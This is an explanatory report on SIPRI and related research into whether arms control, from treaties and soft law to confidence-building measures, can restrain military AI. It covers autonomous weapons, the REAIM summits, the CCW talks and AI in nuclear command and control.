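# SIPRI's research on whether arms control can be adapted to military AI

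## How arms control works and why military AI is hard to fit into it

Arms control is agreed restraint among states on the possession, development, transfer or use of weapons. The term originally meant rules that limited competition in arms, mainly nuclear arms, without reversing it, but its scope has since grown. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes a guide by Jozef Goldblat that counts test bans, limits on where forces may deploy and greater openness in military matters as arms control. States can adopt legally binding rules, such as a treaty (hard law), or make political declarations, codes of conduct and similar commitments without legal force (soft law). They can also take confidence-building measures, such as sharing information or naming a contact point, to reduce mistrust.

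Since the 2010s, diplomats and researchers have asked whether these tools can restrain military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known talks concern autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. Military AI extends well beyond these weapons to intelligence analysis, early warning and software that advises commanders.

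The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute founded in 1966, uses open sources to study conflict, armaments and disarmament. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist who joined in 2014, directs its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. According to his SIPRI staff page, he has briefed the UN Security Council and presented several times to the UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons. SIPRI's reports express their authors' views, and its governing board takes no responsibility for those views.

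The programme began with a study of weapons, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Boulanin and Verbruggen published in November 2017. Three volumes of regional essays on AI and nuclear risk followed between May 2019 and April 2020. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, presented the nuclear project's conclusions in June 2020. That month Boulanin and others also published a study with the International Committee of the Red Cross on limits to autonomy in weapons. Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards turned to civilian AI in November 2020. SIPRI's later publications include a 2023 study of autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law by Bruun, Bo and Goussac, and two 2025 reports on AI and nuclear weapons by Su and colleagues. They also include a report on responsible innovation by Boulanin, Palayer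 and Ovink in November 2025 and one on the procurement of military AI by Goussac and Boulanin in February 2026.

### Limits on systems and limits on use

Boulanin and colleagues describe two approaches to traditional arms control. States can agree to limit the types or number of systems they develop, acquire and use, as in New START, the 2010 treaty that capped Russian and US strategic nuclear arms. They can also agree to limit how they use a technology. The 1907 Hague Convention, for example, prohibited the bombardment of undefended cities.

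To limit missiles, negotiators define which ones count, often by physical features such as range, and agree on a maximum number. Each side then declares what it holds, and the other checks the declaration with its own satellites or by inspection. Persi Paoli and colleagues mention access control, transfer monitoring and inventory checks as accounting methods that suit physical objects. A missile does not turn into something else between inspections, and a state that wants another has to build it.

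The first difficulty with AI is defining it. Boulanin and colleagues call AI a portfolio of techniques that can give some cognitive capability to almost any machine, and they note that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes ordinary. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the American defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre compared a rule of "No AI" to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". AI is also hard to count. A program has no natural unit, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost, so a ceiling of five hundred would have nothing to apply to.

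Nuclear arms treaties tend to separate civilian from military capabilities, but AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, and private companies and research organisations develop most of it. Limits on AI strict enough to constrain armies would also constrain hospitals and carmakers. AI techniques also change quickly, so a list of banned items might be out of date before states ratified it.

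Even with a perfect definition, states would still have to verify compliance. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of an air-defence system, which may run on rules that programmers wrote or on an algorithm trained on data through machine learning. The radar and launchers are the same in both cases, so a rival cannot tell which one the system uses unless the owner discloses it.

Most of the experts at SIPRI's nuclear workshops accepted that numerical limits on military AI would be neither feasible nor desirable. SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, made a broader claim when the institute released its 2025 yearbook, saying that "the old largely numerical formulas of arms control will no longer suffice" (quoted in Connected to India, *Study says use of AI enhances nuclear conflict risk due to miscommunication*).

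Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a ban on a specific type of system, unlike a ceiling, might be possible if states can name what they want to prohibit. But they wrote in 2020 that after six years of CCW talks, states still could not identify which technical characteristics worried them. Lamberth and Scharre see a possible solution in the CCW's own protocol on blinding lasers. It sets no threshold for a laser's power. Instead, it prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so the ban still applies when the technology changes. They judge it a success so far, though it helped that blinding lasers, unlike AI, had little military value.

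Limits on use avoid the problem of definition almost entirely, because they regulate conduct. States could keep autonomous surveillance craft out of certain waters, cap the time such craft may operate, or require that a human take a given decision, and none of these rules depends on how the software was written. Limits on use therefore seem more suitable for AI, but Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime states have complied better with complete bans than with rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. Maritime law, for example, once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but found that this left its submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed merchant ships. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities until August 1940, when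 German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London by mistake. Within weeks, both sides had abandoned their restraint. Several of the use limits suggested in SIPRI's research would apply in peacetime or in a crisis, where this record is less relevant, but it bears directly on rules about conduct in battle.

### Checking what software does

The clearest example of the verification problem is a ban on fully automating nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which states order and direct nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues point out that inspectors would have to read a system's code to confirm that it has no automatic mode, and a nuclear-armed state is unlikely to let them. An agreement might therefore have to go without verification, like the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

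Lamberth and Scharre start from the same difficulty, that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one, and propose four responses. First, inspectors could examine the software. But a state could load a new version as soon as they left, so this method needs either continuous monitoring or functions that engineers have fixed in hardware. With continuous monitoring, an innocent update on the eve of a conflict could trigger an alert and look like cheating. Second, states could regulate physical features. If they feared swarms of small armed drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software, much as cold-war treaties banned whole classes of missile and not only the nuclear-armed ones. Third, they could regulate visible behaviour, such as how an autonomous warship must act near other vessels, and leave the programming to each navy. Fourth, they could restrict the specialised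 chips that developers use to train large models.

The drone and warship proposals work because they control something other than AI, but this creates other problems. A state that gives up small armed drones also gives up remotely piloted ones, and a navy can change a ship's behaviour with one software update. Chips are the part of AI most like missiles, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. But counting them does not show how an army uses a trained model, which takes far less computing power to run than to train. Lamberth and Scharre also report that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021, which makes any computing threshold less effective over time. They accept that a state probably could not see whether a rival was keeping to limits on AI in nuclear command and control. The SIPRI study describes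 the same obstacle to a prohibition in this area, the only prohibition it presents as one that states might accept.

Persi Paoli and colleagues are more hopeful, at least in principle. They point to chemistry and biology, where verification of intangible technology has relied on risk assessment and spot checks instead of strict accounting, and conclude that such verification is possible under an established, binding treaty. The biological case seems to show the difficulty as much as the promise. Government experts examined 21 possible verification measures for the biological weapons convention in the early 1990s, and the convention still has no verification protocol. Military AI adds a layer of secrecy. The UNIDIR researchers describe "double black boxes", in which an opaque algorithm is used inside an organisation that seldom explains itself.

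The three studies disagree about how much verification matters. SIPRI's authors would accept an unverified red line. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ability to verify essential for an agreement to last, though they also observe that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have succeeded without formal inspections. Those exceptions weaken their rule, or at least limit it to weapons that states badly want, which probably include military AI.

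### Treaties, declarations and unilateral steps

A state can commit to the same limit, such as human control over nuclear launch, through a treaty, a joint declaration or its own doctrine. Boulanin and colleagues compare these instruments by what each can achieve and how soon.

According to SIPRI's research, international law, hard or soft, has the greatest normative power but is the slowest to make. Negotiations can take years or decades, and states may agree only to terms that the least willing will accept. Without wide support, the result may hardly change what governments do. A unilateral measure takes effect quickly and directly in the state that adopts it, but other states may not follow or may adopt measures that do not match, and a later government can easily reverse the original measure. The research favours confidence-building measures as a compromise. They need no legal force,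 states can agree on them more readily, and some can include verification.

Unilateral steps can have more influence than the comparison suggests. Persi Paoli and colleagues credit the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems with shaping both the terms of the CCW talks and the positions of some other states. Hard law can also be reversed, as when the United States withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after years of deadlock over alleged Russian violations.

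UNIDIR and SIPRI researchers largely agree on the prospects for a treaty. Persi Paoli and colleagues expected no single treaty on military AI in the foreseeable future. They thought softer tools were more likely to succeed in the short term, but acknowledged that these are hard to verify and enforce. They also suggested an option that requires no new treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, and states could agree that this duty covers AI systems that advise commanders.

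### The REAIM summits

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, are an ongoing test of soft law. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023. A commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore (RSIS, 2025) described that text as very broad and aimed mainly at encouraging further dialogue.

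The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more specific "Blueprint for Action". Of the more than 90 states that sent representatives, 61 supported it, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The principles included compliance with international law, human accountability and appropriate human involvement. Supporting states also agreed to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as quoted in GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The United States endorsed the blueprint, but according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), China, India and Israel did not. The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

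Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Reuters, 2026) reported that only about a third of the governments present endorsed its "Pathways to Action" on the closing day, and that China and the United States did not. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published three weeks later, Harjani and Liu counted 40 endorsements from 85 attending states. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states, still 16 fewer than in Seoul. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states on it.

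The content narrowed as well. An international commission on REAIM, on which Boulanin served as an expert, had made five core recommendations in September 2025. RSIS found two of them in the Spanish document. The three missing recommendations included a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Three texts in three years show that soft law can be developed much faster than the 2020 comparison implied by grouping it with treaties. The warning about wide support has proved more accurate. The Netherlands and South Korea have taken military AI to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on it in 2024 and 2025 and called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) treat the recent UN discussions as a new forum for international norms on military AI.

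Whether any of these forums should aim for a treaty depends partly on why states comply with agreements. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime has restrained exports without being legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre attribute compliance to reciprocity, meaning that each side holds back for fear that the other will respond in kind. If they are right, the absence of China and the United States weakens the Spanish declaration more than its lack of legal force does.

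## Limits on how autonomous weapons are used

The most detailed limits on use in SIPRI's research concern autonomous weapons. In June 2019 the institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a two-day workshop in Stockholm on what human control over these weapons requires in practice. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) draws on the workshop discussion and further research to propose three types of control.

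After a person activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, a stored description that may include heat, weight, speed or an image. The weapon attacks when something matches the profile. Because the environment triggers the attack, the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Someone who fires an ordinary missile may also be mistaken about the target, but has chosen one. An autonomous weapon might strike hours, weeks or even months after activation.

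This problem arises even without advanced AI. A system that follows fixed rules gives the same output for the same input, but its effects still depend on who is near the target at the time. Machine learning adds to the uncertainty because users may not understand how the software reaches its output.

### What the law requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law allows attacks only on combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. It prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. As precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not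 to be military. These duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, not on the weapon.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues describe three ways in which autonomy makes these duties harder to fulfil. One, the "numbers" challenge, is that the rules require value judgements, while the weapon works from sensor data and calculation. Proportionality is the clearest case, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. A commander may use statistics to estimate the harm, but still has to decide how much is excessive.

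The "context" challenge arises because a target's status can change. A house that enemy troops are using may be a military objective, but it stops being one when they leave. A programmer sets the target profile long before the attack, and the user activates the weapon based on assumptions that may no longer hold when it fires.

Users have a duty to limit a weapon's effects, and they can do this only if they can foresee those effects. This creates the "predictability" challenge, which is hardest when a weapon continues to learn after activation and changes how it selects targets.

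The demands of these duties depend partly on when an attack begins. On one view, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues say it begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on the weapon endangers anyone in the area who fits the profile. In a 1982 survey, military lawyers reasoned similarly about mines. On this reading, a weapon that searches an area for two days is carrying out a two-day attack, and the user's assumptions must hold throughout.

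Some objections would remain even if autonomous weapons always hit lawful targets. One ethical argument is that a person must make each decision to kill, because only people can take moral responsibility and recognise the humanity of the target. Engineers might program a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but nobody would be there to show mercy in a situation the engineers had not foreseen. This argument is strongest against weapons that target people, but applied strictly it rules out nearly all autonomous weapons, except possibly those aimed at uninhabited military targets such as missiles.

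### Three controls on one air-defence system

The proposed controls apply to the weapon's parameters of use, its environment and the interaction between human and machine. Armed forces already combine all three in air defence, for example on warships with systems that can detect, select and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves.

The parameters of use restrict what the system may attack, where and for how long. The navy can limit the target profile to missiles, which are military objectives by nature and remain so throughout their flight. It can also set the area the system covers, activate it only when an attack seems likely, and include a fail-safe that shuts it down if it malfunctions.

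To control the environment, the navy declares an exclusion zone and uses radar and radio to warn civilian ships and aircraft to stay out while the system is active. The remaining control is human–machine interaction, in which an operator supervises the system and can veto an engagement or switch it off.

Each control compensates for weaknesses in the others. If the sensors mistook an airliner for a missile, the target profile would not protect it, but the exclusion zone would make an airliner less likely to be there, and an alert operator might notice the error. If twenty missiles arrived at once, the operator would have no time to assess each one, so the ship would depend more on a narrow target profile and an empty zone. An enemy can jam the link between a drone far from its base and its supervisor, so the drone needs tighter limits on its targets and a fail-safe for when it loses contact.

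Participants in the Stockholm workshop tested such combinations on fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination suited all of them. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues therefore propose a general standard under which users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. In a few narrow cases, a weapon that attacks only objects might meet this standard without live supervision. A weapon that attacks people probably could not, because a soldier can surrender or suffer a disabling wound at any moment and would then be protected from attack.

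These controls vary greatly in how easily a rival could check them. A navy has to announce an exclusion zone for it to work, and other states can often see whether a gun is fixed in place. A time limit in software and an operator's attention to a screen are much harder to observe.

### Whether better technology would remove the need for controls

Experts at the workshop disagreed about why the controls are necessary. One group expected that engineers could eventually design weapons that overcome the three legal challenges. In their view, technology is the only limit on autonomy, and a more sophisticated weapon needs less control from its user during an attack. The other group argued that the law requires people to make judgements about context and value, however capable the weapon is.

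Both groups nevertheless accepted the same three measures as the minimum for an attack. Those who trust in technology see the measures as making up for shortcomings that may be temporary, while those who believe that the law demands human judgement see them as a permanent part of complying with it. The agreement is useful in practice but may not last, because the first group will want to relax the controls if sensors and software improve. That group also has reason to resist a treaty that would make the controls permanent.

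Better technology would probably help with some of the challenges more than others. Improved sensors could ease the context challenge by detecting that civilians have entered an area, but they would not determine how many civilian deaths are excessive, because that cannot be measured.

Supporters of autonomy also argue that machines could comply with the law better than people do. The ICRC (2021) replied in a position paper that people use autonomous weapons too, so the comparison should be between people who choose specific targets and people who activate a weapon without knowing what it will strike. It concluded that autonomy makes the effects of an attack harder to anticipate. This is persuasive for a drone searching a town, but less so for missile defence, where a person may be too slow to choose any target.

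Boulanin, Davison and colleagues did not say what legal form the limits should take, a question that has since divided governments. They wrote that the measures could inform new rules, standards or best practices, and SIPRI (2020) listed a new treaty as one option when it announced the study. Leaving the form open allowed both groups to support the findings.

### Why supervision is not enough

Many proposals for human control depend on a supervisor who can intervene. Research on aviation and military automation suggests that people are bad at this kind of supervision, and Boulanin, Davison and colleagues describe three ways they fail.

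Operators may trust a system too much. The more reliable it seems, the less closely they monitor it, especially when they have other tasks. They may also trust it too little and ignore correct information, often because the system has given false alarms or has a confusing display. The study's example is the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 by the USS Vincennes, an American warship with the Aegis combat system. Operators may also lose track of the situation and be unable to recover in time when they suddenly have to intervene.

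According to the study, this loss of awareness led to two friendly-fire incidents involving the American Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. John Hawley, a specialist at the US Army Research Laboratory, said the commander in charge had asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Civil aviation investigators have seen the same pattern when an autopilot abruptly hands control to the pilots, as in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

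These cases show that a legal requirement for a human supervisor can be met without anyone really being in control. They do not show how often supervision fails, since successful interventions attract less attention. The remedies also conflict, because a warning that makes operators more sceptical of a system may lead them to override it when it is right. Training helps if it teaches crews when the system is likely to fail and they repeat it often enough to keep their skills. People also pay more attention when they are actively searching than when they are only monitoring. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues therefore suggest it may be better to leave targeting under direct remote control, except where human reactions are too slow.

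Supervision also takes more people than the word "autonomous" implies. The robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed a formula for the number of humans needed to operate a group of unmanned vehicles safely:

humans = vehicles + payloads + 1

A group of drones needs one person for each drone, one for each payload (equipment the drone carries, such as a camera or a weapon), and one safety officer. One drone with one payload therefore needs three people, ten such drones need 21, and a hundred need 201. Ten separate three-person teams would need 30 people, so operating the drones as a group saves only nine safety officers. However large the group, it never needs fewer than two people per drone.

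Following the formula removes much of the reason for having a swarm. The ICRC lists deploying many armed vehicles with fewer people among the advantages that supporters of autonomous weapons expect. An army that ignored the formula to keep this advantage would have to rely on narrow target profiles, short missions and areas without civilians. The formula is a guide to safe staffing and has no legal force. Murphy and Burke published it in a 2010 book, and more capable software may since have reduced the work of piloting each vehicle. Software cannot so easily replace the people who watch the targets and the surroundings, because their job is to catch its mistakes.

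### The lesson of landmines

The anti-personnel landmine is one of the oldest and simplest autonomous weapons. Its target profile is little more than pressure on a plate, and nobody can supervise it after a soldier buries it. Armed forces therefore relied on controlling the environment, with warning signs, landmarks and fences around mined areas. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues conclude that these measures did not effectively reduce the risk to civilians. In 1997 states adopted the Ottawa Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines.

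Warships also rely on exclusion zones, but a crew enforces the zone and can switch the weapon off when the ship leaves. A mine can stay active long after the fence around it has fallen down and the army that put it up has gone. Controls on the environment therefore seem to work only if someone maintains them for as long as the weapon is live. This is a reason for strict time limits on any autonomous weapon that its user cannot recall, such as a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing contact.

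### From controls to prohibitions

In May 2021, less than a year after the joint study, the ICRC called for new legally binding rules. The study had left open whether limits should be binding, and the ICRC had not previously said whether they should be. It cited the study among the work behind its recommendations.

The ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all other autonomous weapons, states would limit the targets, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, and would require human supervision. These rules closely follow the three types of control from 2020.

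At the time, the proposal would have required armed forces to change little. The ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines, and most existing systems attacked military objects for short periods under supervision. But it warned that many remote-controlled weapons could already identify and track targets, and that a software upgrade or a change of doctrine could let them fire by themselves. Sentry guns at some borders, for example, selected human targets but needed a person to authorise the shot.

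A month later, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) examined how far existing law restricts these weapons. They found that use is lawful only if users can foresee the weapon's effects, limit those effects as the law requires, and trace them back to the people responsible. A weapon whose effects users cannot foresee would most likely be unlawful even without a new treaty.

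But they also found that the law does not specify in general how much human involvement these conditions require. Some states and experts believe that it regulates only effects, and that armed forces may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. Others believe that it also requires people to make certain evaluations. This is essentially the disagreement from the Stockholm workshop, and it weakens the claim that existing law is sufficient, because two states could both comply in good faith and still allow their weapons very different degrees of autonomy.

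### AI that recommends targets

Limits on autonomous weapons may not cover AI decision-support systems, which analyse data and can recommend targets but leave the decision to attack to a person. Because a person makes that decision, these systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, even if their recommendations determine almost every strike.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their 2020 study. Drawing on work by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, they distinguish four arrangements. A person may choose every target independently, choose from a list the system provides, approve a target the system has selected, or only be able to stop an attack the system has begun. Only the fourth is openly autonomous, but the second and third become autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems" if people rubber-stamp the machine's calculations.

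The three types of control also fit decision-support systems poorly. Commanders can set a time limit or an exclusion zone for a weapon, but a program that produces a list of targets has no firing range or flight time. They can exclude hospitals and schools from the list, but beyond such filters they depend largely on human review, the control that the evidence on over-trust casts most doubt on. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac asked whether the CCW process should look beyond autonomous weapons and develop norms to preserve human agency in applying the law more generally. Doing so would cover decision-support systems but also widen a negotiation that states have been unable to begin.

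### The CCW talks in 2026

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", a draft it revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view.

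Even more states supported a binding instrument in principle. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 states in favour and about a dozen against, including Israel, Russia and the United States. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Two days later the ICRC issued *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement warning states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

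Løvold (2026) described how the text changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, supporters then agreed to replace the protocol with an instrument containing "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on the final night, the draft still provided for negotiations on an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

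ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view the outcome positively or negatively.

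The opponents give different reasons. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia's delegation reportedly told others it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. ABC News attributes both countries' resistance to wanting more freedom to develop the weapons.

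As with other unilateral steps, a government can adapt national controls to its own forces, but separate national policies would not resolve the disagreement over how much human judgement the law requires. Adapting the controls is useful because, as the 2020 study found, no single combination of measures suits every weapon.

Løvold argues that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. States did this with anti-personnel mines, which a CCW protocol regulates and the separate Ottawa Treaty prohibits. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would avoid the CCW's consensus rule, but it would bind only the states that joined. If Lamberth and Scharre are right that reciprocity sustains arms control, those states would find it harder to keep to the treaty's limits in a war against an opponent that had not accepted them.

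## Limits and confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear forces

A treaty that binds only willing states would achieve even less in the nuclear field, where nine states hold all the weapons. Boulanin and colleagues spent two years studying how AI might affect relations among those states and what restraints they might accept. SIPRI held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and one in New York for experts from all the regions. Workshop participants and contributors to the project's three volumes of essays came from every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

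SIPRI also reviewed public information on AI in eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel. All eight had made AI a priority, and the United States had published by far the most detailed military plans. But none had said much about AI in its nuclear forces. SIPRI therefore inferred the risks from past automation, the technology's known weaknesses and the workshop debates, and it calls the result informed speculation.

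The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of their nuclear early-warning systems and launch planning in the 1960s, long before the current interest in AI. Both adopted launch on warning, a policy that allows leaders to retaliate as soon as sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. Faster detection gave those leaders more time to decide, and machine learning could give them even more.

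AI could also weaken strategic stability before anyone installs it in a nuclear system. Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or build up their forces. A state that expects a rival's AI to find its hidden missiles may build more of them, put them on higher alert or automate retaliation. It may do so even if it overestimates the rival's AI, because outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of software. But AI can also be stabilising, because a weaker state that uses it to improve its own forces may feel less need to strike early.

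### Three levels of risk

Boulanin and colleagues divide the risks into those of AI in general, military AI and AI in nuclear systems. Any machine-learning system can behave unpredictably, and attackers can mislead it with false inputs or corrupt its training data. Military use can speed up fighting, erode human control over force and cause rivals to misjudge one another's capabilities. In nuclear forces, AI could make a state doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike, or could cause a fault or misunderstanding that helps turn a crisis into nuclear war.

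Different groups have to deal with the problems at each level. Diplomats cannot make machine learning reliable through negotiation, so the general problems need the universities and companies that develop the technology. Armed forces can test their systems and train operators. Only nuclear-armed states can lower the alert level of their weapons or promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions.

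Progress on one level can help with the others. For example, a dependable way to test machine learning would be useful to hospitals, armies and nuclear commanders. But more reliable AI would not remove every nuclear risk, and it could increase some of them, because the better a system is at finding an enemy's submarines, the more it threatens that enemy.

### From a false alarm to a launch decision

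Workshop participants in Stockholm and New York paid particular attention to a modern version of the Petrov incident. At about 00:30 on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed five missiles approaching from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supervising the system, checked other intelligence with his team but could not tell whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm because he knew the system's technical limits and thought it made no sense for the United States to start a war with only five missiles.

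American systems failed too. In November 1979 a software simulation of a Soviet attack somehow entered the live warning display, and in June 1980 a single faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Both times officers found the error by checking the raw sensor data, but some US forces had already gone on alert.

In the workshop scenario, a machine-learning system wrongly reports an attack, and commanders have minutes to decide whether to launch. The software may have misread its data, or someone may have fed its sensors a false signal. Boulanin and colleagues recommend using several types of sensor and separate algorithms trained on different data to catch the error at this point.

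The value of this safeguard depends on whether the systems fail independently. Suppose two detectors each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only about once in a million days. If they learned from the same flawed data, they could raise false alarms together almost as often as either does alone. Requiring both to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each detects 99 per cent of them, independently of the other, both will detect only about 98 per cent, and a state that fears a surprise attack may not accept the lower rate.

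If the false alarm gets through to the operators, they are prone to the same errors as other supervisors of automated systems. The proposed safeguards are displays that help operators understand the situation, training in how the system fails, and human analysts who check each warning against other intelligence. Petrov could draw on his knowledge of Oko's faults, but his successors may find it harder to learn the faults of opaque machine-learning software.

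Because the operators may still pass the alarm on, Boulanin and colleagues want states to keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that launch weapons, with people as the only link between them. One workshop expert added that the people who run early warning should not also authorise a launch. Leaders should never make that decision on a single source of information. Boulanin and colleagues knew of no reliable methods for testing machine learning in 2020, and they also advise states to keep it out of the most critical systems, above all command and control, until engineers have such methods.

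The experts disagreed about how likely such a failure was. One Russian participant said that "Petrov incidents" happen all the time, and that states with weapons on alert already require confirmation from several systems. Others replied that an insecure state, such as North Korea, might lack the money or the will to be so careful. Most of these precautions are also harder to keep in a crisis, when the pressure to act and the fear of missing an attack are greatest.

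A false alarm can also begin outside the warning system. In another scenario, someone circulates fake videos of American soldiers dying in a chemical attack in Syria, followed by fake evidence that US nuclear forces have gone on high alert. Other nuclear-armed states raise their alert levels in response. Intelligence agencies would probably expose the fakes before anyone used a nuclear weapon, but participants from India and Pakistan worried that some states would be less prepared than others.

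Boulanin and colleagues doubt that AI alone would trigger nuclear use. They think several other things would also have to go wrong at the same time, and they consider political tension, poor communication and unclear signals at least as important. When SIPRI announced the findings, co-author Lora Saalman described AI technologies as "enablers" that were unlikely to be the trigger. If so, measures unrelated to software might reduce the danger just as much. The researchers favour promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and taking weapons off high alert so that leaders have longer to check a warning, but they saw little chance that Russia or the United States would agree to either.

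### Full automation as a possible limit

Most workshop participants thought it too early for a treaty on AI and nuclear weapons. The discussion had barely begun, and the nuclear non-proliferation regime already faced other difficult problems. But all the participants were uneasy about using AI to fully automate nuclear command and control. They considered it morally wrong and thought it would greatly increase the risk of accidental or inadvertent nuclear war.

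In 2020 no agreement prevented a state from automating its nuclear launch decisions. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that states might agree to prohibit full automation under international law. A ban would leave states free to use AI for everything else they value, which makes it easier to accept but also limits what it would achieve. Boulanin and colleagues doubted that any major nuclear power would seriously consider full automation, so a ban would mainly guard against a change of mind, for instance by a government that feared an attack on its leadership.

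The Soviet Union came close to automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 1985 it deployed Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. SIPRI's description of the system relies on an account by the journalist David Hoffman. Once someone had switched it on, Perimetr checked whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and whether communication with the General Staff had been lost. If both were true, it began the launch process and passed authority to the crew of a protected bunker.

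On this account, a ban on full automation might not have covered Perimetr, because people still took the last step. But software would have determined when a few officers in a bunker gained the power to start a nuclear war. The system was also meant to be stabilising, because leaders who were sure of retaliation had less reason to launch early on a doubtful warning. The United States built no equivalent because it feared a malfunction.

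States could instead commit to keeping meaningful human control over the launch decision. They could also promise not to use AI-enabled cyberattacks to interfere with one another's nuclear command and control, or deepfakes to target decision makers. Like a ban, these promises would have to rely largely on trust.

### Building confidence without a treaty

One workshop scenario shows where confidence-building measures could help. Russian sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown underwater object. Russia takes it for a submarine or an autonomous torpedo and puts its naval and air forces on high alert. The United States detects this and does the same. The object is actually a surveillance drone. A US ally without nuclear weapons has lost control of it and told no one.

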